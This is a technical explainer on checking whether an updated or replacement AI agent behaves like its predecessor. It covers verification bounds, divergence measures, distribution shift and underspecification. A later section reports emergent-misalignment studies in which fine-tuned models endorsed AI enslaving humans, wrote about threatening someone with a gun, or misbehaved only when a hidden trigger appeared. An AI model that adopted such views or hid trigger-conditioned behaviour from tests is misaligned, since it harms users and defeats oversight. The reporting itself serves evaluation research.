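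Swapping the two units, along with the weights on their outputs, changes all six weights but leaves the network's output the same for every input. The distance between the old and new lists of weights is 12. Each list has a length of 6.2, so the distance could be at most 12.4. A layer with 1,000 units has more than $10^{2{,}500}$ orderings, all with the same behaviour.

Rescaling has the same effect. Because ReLU$(2z)$ is twice ReLU$(z)$, one can double the weights in one layer and halve those in the next without changing the output. A proof in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) uses this rescaling to give every layer the same size. A large distance between two networks' weights is therefore not evidence of drift.

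### How much a change in weights can change the output

A small distance between weights is more informative. The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix $W_i$, written $\|W_i\|_2$, is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any input. Neyshabur and colleagues give a bound in terms of these norms in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017). Take a ReLU network with $d$ layers and add a matrix $U_i$ to the weights of each layer, where $\|U_i\|_2$ is at most $1/d$ of $\|W_i\|_2$. For an input $x$, the output changes by at most

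$$e\,\|x\|\left(\prod_{i=1}^{d}\|W_i\|_2\right)\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. Suppose there are ten layers and each changes by 1%, so that the sum is 0.1. If every layer has a norm of 1, the output changes by at most 0.27 times the size of the input. If every layer has a norm of 2, the product is 1,024 and the bound is 278 times the size of the input.

The proof bounds how much the difference grows at each layer. With norms of 1, each new layer stretches the existing difference by a factor of at most 1.01, and its changed weights add at most 0.01 times the size of the input. After ten layers, the difference is at most $1.01^{10}-1$, or about 0.105. The published bound is larger because its factor of $e$ must also hold for changes of up to 10% per layer. The bound of 0.105 can't be lowered, because a chain of ten units that each multiply a positive number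 by 1 reaches it exactly if every weight rises to 1.01.

With weights of 2, the same chain multiplies its input by 1,024 before the change and 1,131 after it. The difference of about 107 is large, but it is only 10.5% of the original output. In a wide network, the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most, so the output is usually much smaller than the product of the norms would suggest. The bound must still cover the case where these directions line up perfectly, so it can be many times larger than the output itself.

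*Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) uses the bound in reverse to find how much the weights can change for a desired margin, which is the gap between the highest output and the second highest. If the output vector moves by at most $D$, the gap between any two outputs changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,D$, so the agent's choice can't change if the margin is larger than $\sqrt{2}\,D$. For a margin of 0.1 times the input size and ten layers with norms of 1, each layer can change by up to 0.26%. With norms of 2, the limit is about 0.00025%, which even a brief round of further training could easily exceed.

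All these figures are for the worst direction of weight change. According to *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026), changing the weights in some directions reduces a network's margin much more than in others, so two updates of equal size can have very different effects. The bound also applies only to plain ReLU networks. The attention layers in language models need a separate analysis because they multiply activations by one another.

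### Following the difference through both networks

Norms capture little of what two particular networks compute. Differential verification gets tighter bounds on how far their outputs can differ by tracking the difference between the networks layer by layer, for all inputs in a chosen region at once. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) developed it in *ReluDiff* for networks with the same structure, such as a network and a compressed copy whose weights have fewer digits.

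Suppose the old network computes ReLU$(2.1x)$ and the new one ReLU$(2x)$, for $x$ between −1 and 1. Analysed separately, the old output lies between 0 and 2.1 and the new one between 0 and 2. This analysis ignores the fact that both networks receive the same $x$, so it can only bound the difference between −2 and 2.1. The differential method starts with the difference before the ReLU, $2.1x - 2x = 0.1x$, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. ReLU never makes a difference larger, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.1.

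In a deeper network, the program repeats this for each layer. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the values that enter a layer in the old and new networks, and let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the layer's weights. Then

$$w_1a_1 - w_2a_2 = w_1(a_1-a_2) + (w_1-w_2)\,a_2$$

The first term carries the existing difference forward, and the second adds the difference caused by this layer's weights. At each ReLU, the difference passes through unchanged if both units are certain to be positive, and disappears if both are certain to be negative. If either unit's sign is uncertain, ReluDiff usually has to widen its bound to cover all the possibilities. If the bound on the difference in the final output is below a permitted difference $\epsilon$, this proves that the networks' outputs stay within $\epsilon$ of each other across the region. Otherwise, ReluDiff checks some sample inputs for a counterexample, then divides the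 region into smaller parts, where fewer units are uncertain, and repeats the analysis on each.

As a simple test, Paulsen and colleagues tried to prove that a network gives the same output as an identical copy of itself. ReluDiff did so in under a second. ReluVal, a tool designed for single networks, timed out after several hours, and DeepPoly, another such tool, could not have succeeded however long it ran. Across 842 properties of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, digit recognition and human activity recognition, ReluDiff proved 745, while no other tool proved more than 413.

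Uncertain units are the main source of slack. ReluDiff replaces their difference with a fixed range, which discards its relation to the input. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NEURODIFF*, use sloping bounds that preserve some of this relation. They also give some hidden differences a symbol of their own, so that errors can partly cancel in later layers. They illustrate the gain with a network of two inputs, two hidden layers and one output, and a copy whose weights they rounded to whole numbers:

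| Method | Proven range of the difference |
|---|---|
| Analysing each network separately | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, with sloping bounds only | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, with extra symbols as well | −1.65 to 1.18 |

The networks are the same in every row, so any reduction in the range is a reduction in the method's own error.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool that writes each range as a zonotope, which is a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. When the program subtracts one quantity from another, the part that depends on the same unknowns in the same way cancels. In a worked example in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), the difference between two identical networks stays at zero through every layer, while analysing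 each network separately accumulates error.

These methods depend on pairing each unit in the old network with one in the new. Pruning, rounding or light retraining leaves the pairs recognisable. A network trained from scratch may have its units in a different order, which would make the weight differences $w_1-w_2$ large even if the two networks behaved identically. Teuber and colleagues acknowledge that larger weight differences can reduce the advantage of their method.

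### What a proof of equivalence covers

Two networks are $\epsilon$-equivalent over a region if their outputs differ by less than $\epsilon$ for every input in it. They are top-1 equivalent if they give the highest output to the same action or class for every input in the region. If an agent always takes the action with the highest output, replacing its network leaves its actions in the region unchanged only if the two networks are top-1 equivalent. $\epsilon$-equivalence doesn't guarantee this, because a small change can reverse the order of two nearly equal outputs.

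Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the differences between two networks helps a lot in proving $\epsilon$-equivalence but hardly at all in proving top-1 equivalence. On one set of tests with digit-recognition networks, it raised the number of $\epsilon$-equivalence proofs from 23 to 352. On a similar set for top-1 equivalence, the number of proofs fell from 895 to 885, because the extra calculations took time without ruling out any switches in the preferred class. The old network's preferred class may be only barely ahead somewhere in the region, so even a small bound on the difference can fail to rule out a switch.

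They therefore propose a weaker property, which requires the new network to choose the same class only where the old one is confident. If the old network's softmax gives its preferred class a probability of at least $c$, that class is ahead of every other by at least

$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

With softmax probabilities, 90% confidence in an action means that its output leads every other by at least 2.2. If no output can change by more than 1, the action gap condition makes any lead above 2 safe, so the two networks must agree wherever the old one is more than 88.1% confident. The guarantee does not cover the uncertain cases, where a switch is most likely. It is also of little use if it can be proved only at extreme confidence, and a few networks needed a threshold of 99.99999%.

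Compressed networks are also often not equivalent to the originals. VeryDiff compared networks for aircraft collision avoidance with copies that lacked 5% to 30% of their units, counting them as equivalent if their outputs differed by at most 0.05. It proved equivalence in 150 of 306 tests and found a counterexample in 153. In 701 tests on digit recognition, with a permitted difference of 1, it proved equivalence in 352, refuted it in 62, and left the rest undecided after two minutes each. The digit recognition tests covered variations on 100 reference images, so each proof applied to only a small part of all possible inputs.

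The largest networks in these experiments had three hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 2.9 million weights, while large language models have billions. Computing power alone is unlikely to close this gap, because both $\epsilon$-equivalence and top-1 equivalence are coNP-complete, and every known algorithm for such problems can take exponentially long in the worst case. Formal tools for large models check something different. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) concerns implementations of the same model in different software frameworks. Such a check could help a shop that moved its model to new software, but not one that was replacing GPT-5 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

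### Keeping updates inside a certified region

Differential verification can check a new network only once it is finished. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) instead describes how to certify a region of weights in advance. This region, called a locally invariant domain, is a connected set of weights that includes the current ones, and every network in it meets a stated requirement, such as 90% accuracy on the original task. Developers can then update the network with any method and any data, provided that the final weights are inside the region.

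In practice the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Suppose a simple version of the shop's agent refunds a customer if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is positive, and its weights are 1 and −1. For a deserving customer with $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, the score is 1. If each weight may move by up to 0.3, the lowest possible score is $0.7\times2 - 1.3\times1 = 0.1$, so every agent in the box refunds this customer. If training on new complaints would change the weights to 0.4 and −0.9, the score would be −0.1 and the customer would get no refund. Projection moves any weight outside its range to the nearest limit, which gives weights of 0.7 and −0.9 and a score of 0.5.

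For a larger network, a program feeds a box of weights (a range for each weight) through the layers to find the lowest possible output for the correct class and the highest for every other class. If the correct class's lowest output is above the highest output of every other class, every network in the box gets that case right. This check takes at most four times as long as running the network normally. An optimiser then widens the box as far as it can while enough cases still pass the check. To protect several earlier tasks, developers keep the weights inside the boxes for all of them.

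If the program certifies 80% of the sample cases, every network in the box answers those same cases correctly, so the old and updated networks can disagree on at most 20% of the sample. Without certification, two networks that are each 80% accurate can disagree on up to 40% of cases, because they may make mistakes on different cases.

To extend the guarantee beyond the sample, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues subtract a margin for sampling error. With $N$ cases drawn independently from the original task, and a probability $\beta$ of being wrong, the margin for accuracy is

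$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

For $\beta = 0.05$, this is 12.2 percentage points with 100 cases and 1.2 with 10,000. If the cases were used to choose the box, the calculation is too optimistic. The guarantee covers only new cases of the same kind, so it does not hold after a distribution shift.

A safe box may leave a network little room to learn. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a small network on one pair of handwritten digits, computed a box, and then trained the network on a second pair while keeping its weights inside the box. Its accuracy on the new digits averaged only 20%. The optimiser had tended to give wide ranges to weights that hardly mattered and narrow ranges to weights that the new task needed. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used some data from the second task to decide which weights needed room to change. Without such data, the best average was 39%.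 In a separate timing comparison, training on two tasks took 43 seconds with the certified method and 16 seconds with ordinary training.

For large models, the guarantee covers only a small component. The researchers took text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) from models by companies including OpenAI and Voyage AI. They trained a single linear layer on these embeddings to detect hate speech, certified a box for that layer, and then updated it on five other datasets. The certificates gave useful lower limits on accuracy for the original dataset, and accuracy on the new datasets was sometimes as good as with an uncertified method. The embedding models stayed frozen. If a supplier replaced one, the certificate would no longer apply, because the linear layer would receive different inputs.

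The same approach could in principle cover every layer of a large model. But ranges widen as they pass through a deep network, so the early layers would need limits so narrow that those layers could barely change. For now, the method suits a developer who owns a small classifier and updates it often.

### Small KL divergence, large changes in rare actions

When weights are private or architectures differ, one can still compare the probabilities that two models give to each action. KL divergence is a common measure, but it weights each log ratio by the probability of the action, so a rare action contributes little even if its probability changes by a large factor.

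Suppose the old agent deletes a customer's account without being asked once in a million decisions, and the new agent does it once in a hundred. The relative probabilities of all its other actions stay the same. The KL divergence with the new agent first is

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.082$$

With the old agent first, it is only about 0.010. Over 1,000 decisions, the old agent would have a 0.1% chance of deleting at least one account, while the new agent would almost certainly delete several. Making the action rarer to begin with adds surprisingly little to the KL divergence:

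| Old probability | New probability | KL divergence, new agent first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.036 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.082 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.151 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 | 0.220 |

Averaging over situations can hide even more. Suppose the two agents behave identically except when a customer threatens to sue, which happens in one conversation out of 1,000. In that situation the new agent always deletes the account, whereas the old one did so once in a million times. The KL divergence there is 13.8 nats, but the average over all conversations is just 0.014. (These are figures per decision, and KL divergence adds up over a long task.)

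The total variation distance (TV) in the original example is 0.01, equal to the change in the probability of deletion. TV limits the expected harm if the cost of a single mistake has a known maximum. With a maximum cost of £1,000 per decision, a TV of 0.01 can add at most £10 to the average cost. If there is no maximum, neither a small TV nor a small KL divergence limits the average cost.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that two policies can be close in KL divergence and still have very different average rewards. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the old policy, meaning that the probability of very high rewards falls more slowly than any exponential, then a new policy can have an average reward as high as one likes while its KL divergence from the old policy is as small as one likes.

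For example, suppose the old policy earns more than $r$ with probability $1/r^2$ for any $r$ above 1. Its average reward is 2, and it earns more than 100 million with probability $10^{-16}$. If a new policy earns that much with probability $10^{-4}$, its average reward is above 10,000, but its KL divergence from the old policy can be less than 0.003 nats. If the old policy instead had an exponential tail, earning more than $r$ with probability $e^{-r}$, the same increase in average reward would require a KL divergence of about 10,000 nats.

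Developers who train language models often penalise KL divergence from an earlier model to limit the damage from errors in the reward, which is only an estimate of what people want. Kwa and colleagues show that if those errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an extremely high reward even with this penalty, while being no more useful than the original model. However, when they measured the tails of some existing reward models, the results were consistent with light-tailed errors, and they don't claim that their theorem explains failures in today's models.

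A limit on the ratio of probabilities would rule out the account-deletion example. If the new agent's probability for every action is at most twice the old agent's, an action with a one-in-a-million chance under the old agent has at most a two-in-a-million chance under the new one. Checking this requires the probabilities themselves, because a sample of a few thousand actions would probably contain no deletions by the old agent. Like the other distances, the ratio would have to be small in every situation the agent might meet.

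### Similar outputs from different internal representations

Two models can also give nearly the same outputs while representing their inputs in unrelated ways. This doesn't affect behaviour as long as the outputs stay close. But developers sometimes attach components to a model's internal representation, such as a linear detector for hate speech, and these may stop working when the model changes. Different representations are also a reason not to assume that the two models' outputs will be close on untested inputs.

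*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of models that includes language models such as GPT-2 and many image classifiers. Each model turns an input $x$ into a vector (a list of numbers) $f(x)$, the input's embedding, and has another vector $g(y)$ for each possible output $y$. The probability of $y$ is proportional to $e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}$, so an output is likely if its vector points in a similar direction to the embedding.

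If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their embeddings are varied enough, then one model's embeddings are a linear transformation of the other's. A detector attached to the old embeddings could then be converted to work with the new ones. Nielsen and colleagues prove that this linear relationship can fail when the probabilities are only nearly the same. For any KL divergence above zero, however small, they can construct two models whose divergence is below it but whose embeddings are far from linearly related.

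In their construction, the lists $g(y)$ all have the same length $\rho$ and point in different directions. The second model assigns these directions to different outputs and moves the embeddings to match, so both models prefer the same output for every input. As $\rho$ grows, both become almost certain of that output. They still disagree about which of the other outputs are more likely, but those probabilities become so small that they hardly affect the KL divergence. The embeddings themselves stay where they are. Some of the measurements were:

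| Length $\rho$ | KL divergence | Correlation between embeddings | Proposed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 1.3176 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 | 1.3171 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 1.3172 |

The correlation is the average after the best linear matching, so 1 would mean that the embeddings are linearly related.

The last column is the log-likelihood variance distance, which Nielsen and colleagues propose as an alternative. Its main terms compare logarithms of probabilities without weighting them by the probabilities, so unlikely outputs still count. For an output $y$, one of these terms is

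$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\left[\frac{\log p(y|x)}{\psi(y)} - \frac{\log p'(y|x)}{\psi'(y)}\right]}$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the two models' probabilities. The scale $\psi(y)$ is the standard deviation, across inputs, of the log ratio between the probability of $y$ and that of a fixed reference output, and $\psi'(y)$ is the same for the other model. The full distance is the largest of several such terms, including some that compare different outputs for the same input.

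If this distance is at most $\epsilon$ and the models meet some technical conditions, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of entries in an embedding. Dissimilarity is zero when the representations match up to rotation and rescaling, and the bound is informative only when it is below 1. With two entries, $\epsilon$ must therefore be below 0.25, and with 1,000 entries it must be below 0.0005. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound isn't tight. The current theorem also requires comparing all outputs but one, which for a language model means tens of thousands of tokens.

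Experiments with trained networks give some support to the concern. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, using two-dimensional embeddings for plotting, and got test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. The cluster of truck images lay between cars and ships in one network, but between cars and horses in the other. The correlation between the embeddings was 0.55. But the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly identical. The experiment shows that networks with different representations can perform similarly, but doesn't show that such differences occur in practice when outputs are nearly identical. The proposed distance between the two networks was about 1.55, too large for the theorem to guarantee anything. In simpler tests on artificial data, wider networks tended to be closer by this distance and to have more similar representations.

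## When does agreement on tested inputs carry over to new conditions?

Suppose the shop runs its old and new agents on a large sample of last year's complaints, and they choose different actions in 1% of cases. If next year's complaints are of the same kinds but in different proportions, simple bounds limit how often the agents will disagree. The test results give no evidence about kinds of complaint that the test could never have included. If the agents agree on those, it must be for another reason, such as both being good enough at the task that they have little room to differ.

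### Three bounds for a change in the mix

Let $P$ be the distribution of tested complaints and $Q$ the distribution of new ones. If both agents choose without randomness, there is a fixed set $A$ of complaints on which they disagree, with $P(A) = 0.01$. (The shop can only estimate this figure from its sample, which adds a sampling error.) No event's probability can change by more than the TV between $P$ and $Q$, so

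$$Q(A) \le P(A) + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.05, the agents disagree on at most 6% of new complaints. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a similar bound for a model's error rate, with an extra term because the correct answers may differ between the two sets of data. Here the old agent's answers take the place of the correct ones, and the old agent follows the same rule on both sets, so the extra term is zero.

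Another bound uses the density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, which is how many times more common a complaint $x$ has become. If no complaint has become more than $r$ times as common, then

$$Q(A) \le r\,P(A)$$

With a ratio of 10, the agents can disagree on at most 10% of complaints. They reach this limit if every complaint on which they disagree becomes ten times as common.

The chi-squared divergence averages the squared deviation of this ratio from 1:

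$$\chi^2(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

To get a bound from it, score each complaint 1 if the agents disagree and 0 if they agree. The change in disagreement, $Q(A)-P(A)$, is the covariance between this score and the density ratio under $P$. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

$$Q(A) \le P(A) + \sqrt{P(A)\,(1-P(A))\,\chi^2}$$

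For a chi-squared divergence of 3, this is $0.01 + \sqrt{0.0297}$, or about 18%.

Which bound is tightest depends on the change. Starting from 1% disagreement in each case, they give:

| Change in the complaints | TV bound | Density-ratio bound | Chi-squared bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only kinds that made up a tenth of the old complaints remain | 91% | 10% | 31% |
| Kinds that made up half the old complaints vanish, and one rare kind grows from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 51% | none | 15% |
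| 2% of complaints are of a kind that the test could not include | 3% | none | none |

In the middle case, the shop can get a tighter bound by treating the rare kind separately. That kind makes up 1% of the new complaints, so it adds at most 1% disagreement. No other kind has become more than twice as common, so the rest add at most 2%, for a total of at most 3%.

### Inputs that the test could never produce

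Suppose the shop took its test sample from a form that offered only fixed options, so no customer could threaten to sue. In the new conditions, 2% of customers do. The density ratio for them is a positive number divided by zero, so both it and the chi-squared divergence are infinite. The TV bound is still useful, but only because it counts all of these complaints as possible disagreements. If every new complaint were a threat to sue, the TV would be 1 and this bound would be useless too.

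The new agent's behaviour in *threat* could be different without affecting any test result, so the results are compatible with both perfect agreement on threats and none at all. A better formula wouldn't solve this. Evidence about threats has to come from somewhere else, such as the agents' weights or training.

### Counting only the disagreements that the models could have

TV allows for any event at all, including ones that have nothing to do with how the two models differ. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study models that learn from one kind of data and then have to work on another, a problem known as domain adaptation. The theory uses a distance between the two kinds of data that depends on a class $\mathcal{H}$ of possible models. This H-delta-H divergence considers only sets of inputs on which some two models in the class disagree.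 As *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) explains, half the divergence is the largest change in disagreement for any such pair:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) = \max_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}} \left|\,P(h \ne h') - Q(h \ne h')\,\right|$$

If half the divergence is 0.03, the shop's 1% can rise to at most 4%.

This works well for simple models. Suppose each agent refunds every order below some price, and the limit is £50 for the old agent and £52 for the new one. Any two agents of this type disagree only on orders priced between their limits, so the shop needs to know only how much the share of orders in any price range has changed. Complaints in a different language or twice as long don't affect how often the agents disagree, because these agents respond only to price.

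The divergence is also easier to estimate than TV. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) notes that this kind of divergence was introduced because nobody can accurately estimate the $L_1$ distance (twice the TV) between arbitrary distributions from finite samples. When the inputs are full texts, hardly any new complaint repeats an old one word for word, so the shop learns nothing by comparing frequencies directly.

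Large neural networks lose this advantage. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) describes a closely related divergence as depending on how well the class can tell the two kinds of data apart, and a large network can separate almost any two collections of texts. Given 1,000 old complaints and 1,000 new ones, all worded differently, a rich enough class contains two networks that agree on every old complaint and disagree on every new one. The estimate of half the divergence is then 1, its highest possible value, even if both samples came from the same week. More data wouldn't entirely fix the bound either, because half the divergence equals the TV if the class contains every possible yes-or-no rule.

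The class is much smaller if both models share a fixed component. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) notes that the divergence can be small if a fixed representation of the inputs suits the task. This could help a team that keeps its embeddings frozen and retrains only a final layer, but not one that replaces the whole language model.

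To estimate the divergence, the shop needs a sample of new complaints. It could instead run both agents on that sample and count the disagreements directly, without knowing any correct answers. The divergence is therefore most useful when one of the models is no longer available. Many customers, for example, will lose access to GPT-5 once OpenAI stops serving it.

Domain adaptation researchers usually want to bound errors, which is harder than bounding disagreement. Their bound includes the divergence and a term for how well the best single model in the class could do on both kinds of data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that reducing the divergence may not be enough if no model does well on both. Suppose the shop stops refunding sale items in January but forgets to update the agents' instructions. Both agents may keep refunding those items, so they would agree with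 each other but both be wrong each time.

### Shift that the agent itself causes

New products or a postal strike would change the complaints whichever model the shop used. But a new model can also cause a distribution shift by acting differently. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that a language-model agent's plans influence the world and what the agent observes next. Such a shift depends on the disagreements that the shop is trying to measure.

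Suppose the agents disagree in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations that the old agent meets, weighted by occupancy. Let $T$ be the TV between the two agents' occupancies of situations. Each situation after the first results from the situation and action one step earlier. The existing difference in situations therefore contributes at most $\gamma T$ to $T$, and the new agent's different actions contribute at most $\gamma\epsilon$:

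$$T \le \gamma T + \gamma\epsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

By the TV bound, the agents then disagree in at most $\epsilon + T$ of the situations that the new agent meets, which is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With 1% disagreement and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is 10%. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100%, so there is no guarantee.

The 10% can occur. Suppose the agents make different first decisions on a tenth of all complaints and agree in every other situation the old agent reaches. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first step accounts for a tenth of the occupancy, so the disagreement measured on the old agent's runs is 1%. Suppose also that on those complaints the new agent's first decision starts an endless argument with the customer, in which the old agent would have answered differently at every step. The disagreement on the new agent's runs is then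 10%.

No argument of this kind appears in the old agent's logs, so replaying them can't reveal the problem. The shop could instead let the new agent handle a small share of complaints and run the old model at each step to see what it would have done. This measures disagreement in the situations the new agent creates. It doesn't cover later changes from outside, and it may miss slower effects, such as customers learning that refunds have become easier to get.

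### Equal test scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses this kind of hidden difference under the name underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data but behave differently elsewhere. For example, suppose every customer who reported damage last year also attached a photo. One model might learn to refund because of the word "damaged" and another because of the photo. They would agree on every test case but disagree when a customer wrote "damaged" without attaching a photo. The random starting weights could determine which model the shop gets.

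Training a model on a narrow task can change its answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The resulting model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of held-out tasks. It also expressed misaligned views, such as that AI should enslave humans, in 20% of its answers to eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, including what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o never did. After the same kind of training, the rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, and weaker models hardly showed the effect.

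Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code with requests in which the user explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Neither caused similar misalignment. Two models can therefore learn from identical code and still answer unrelated questions very differently, and comparing the code alone might well not reveal the difference. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intent implied by the training examples.

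The format of the questions mattered too. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers in the form of Python strings, misalignment increased in every model trained on insecure code, including models that had shown none on the plain questions. They also trained GPT-4o on number sequences that a copy of the model had written under instructions to be evil, leaving the instructions out of the training data. The resulting misalignment was strongest when the test questions imitated the layout of the number tasks. In another experiment, they produced models that were misaligned only if the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. A test that never includes the trigger can't distinguish such a model from a harmless one.

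### Which models resisted

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each open model on secure code and another on insecure code, using two random seeds. Each version completed 240 sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure one, to account for the general decline that any further training may cause.

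GPT-4o again became misaligned. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so on both seeds. Llama-3.1-70B and two others did so on one seed, and the remaining seven on neither. One sentence began with what the model would do if someone betrayed its trust. The DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

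Larger models deteriorated more, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and decline in score, although models with over 200 billion parameters account for most of this pattern. Schreiber and Goldstein also note that Betley and colleagues' eight questions were selected as interesting cases. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the misalignment rate was 6%, compared with 20% on the original eight.

Training on reckless medical advice had a much wider effect, with all 12 open models scoring worse on the sentence completions. This may be partly because advice about patient safety is close in subject to the benchmark's questions about harm. Seven of the 12 also got worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. So the same model may resist one kind of training data and not another, and showing no decline after training on insecure code doesn't mean it is stable in general.

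Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of their models during training. In five of the seven cases where insecure code caused misalignment, an earlier copy had learned at least 90% of the task without showing significant misalignment. Betley and colleagues, who tested a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, had doubted that stopping training early would prevent misalignment. The two groups used different models and questions, which may explain the disagreement.

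Passing a test on ordinary prompts can reveal little about how a model will respond to others. The early copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B both passed the ordinary sentence completions. When Schreiber and Goldstein added adversarial prompts, the DeepSeek copy did about as badly as its counterpart trained on secure code, while the Qwen copy behaved like the fully trained, misaligned model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a similar result by Dubiński and colleagues. Three methods for preventing misalignment made it depend on contextual triggers, some of them harmless prompts, though they also made it less frequent when triggered.

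Even models with the same misalignment rate can misbehave in different ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice recommended harmful things. The paper describes the cause of emergent misalignment as contested, but the effect seems partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activations before narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

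All of these experiments used deliberately bad training data, so the shop can't use them to estimate how likely such a difference is between two commercial models. They show that a narrow difference in training can affect behaviour far outside the subject of that training, and that changing the format of the questions may be enough to reveal the effect.

### Why two capable agents might have to agree

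There is also good reason to think that agreement is sometimes more than luck. Two agents that both do well across many different conditions must both have learned something about how their shared environment works. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this. An agent with low regret (little reward lost compared with the best policy) under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model, which describes what causes what and so what an intervention would do.

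Suppose refunding an honest customer earns 1, refunding a fraudster loses 4, and declining earns nothing. If a fraction $F$ of complaints is fraudulent, refunding earns $1-5F$ on average, so it is the better choice when $F$ is below 20%. Let $f$ be the normal rate of fraud, which an observer doesn't know. The observer tells the agent that a fraction $m$ of complaints has been replaced with fraudulent ones, and asks whether it would refund. The total rate of fraud is now

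$$F = m + (1-m)f$$

If an optimal agent switches from refunding to declining at $m = 0.1$, then $F$ is 0.2 at that point, so $f$ must be about 11%. The observer has learned the fraud rate just by watching the agent's choices. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such switching points to reconstruct the whole causal model.

The method still works if the agent isn't quite optimal. With a regret of at most 0.05, the agent must switch at a fraud rate between 19% and 21%. Switching at $m = 0.1$ then implies that $f$ is between 10% and 12.2%. For small regrets, the error grows in proportion to the regret.

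The theorem assumes that the agent does well under every mixture of a broad class of interventions on every variable in the environment, and that it knows which shift has occurred. It also assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the best policy depends on the environment. The proof excludes tasks in which the agent's action changes the environment, although Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to them. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, and the exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects only the spread of the rewards and never their average. The reconstructed model covers only what influences the reward, so two agents could still have different expectations about things that don't, such as whether customers will say thank you.

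Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents whose actions do change the environment. These agents receive a goal, such as reaching one state and then another. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of steps that the agent has to complete in order. If the agent achieves every goal up to depth $n$ with at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible probability, an observer can work out every transition probability $p$ from its choices, with an error of at most

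$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The observer in effect offers the agent a bet. Suppose a customer answers a request for details with probability 0.3. The agent can commit to getting at most $k$ answers from the next 100 requests, or to getting more than $k$. An optimal agent chooses the more likely outcome, so its choice switches when $k$ is around 30.

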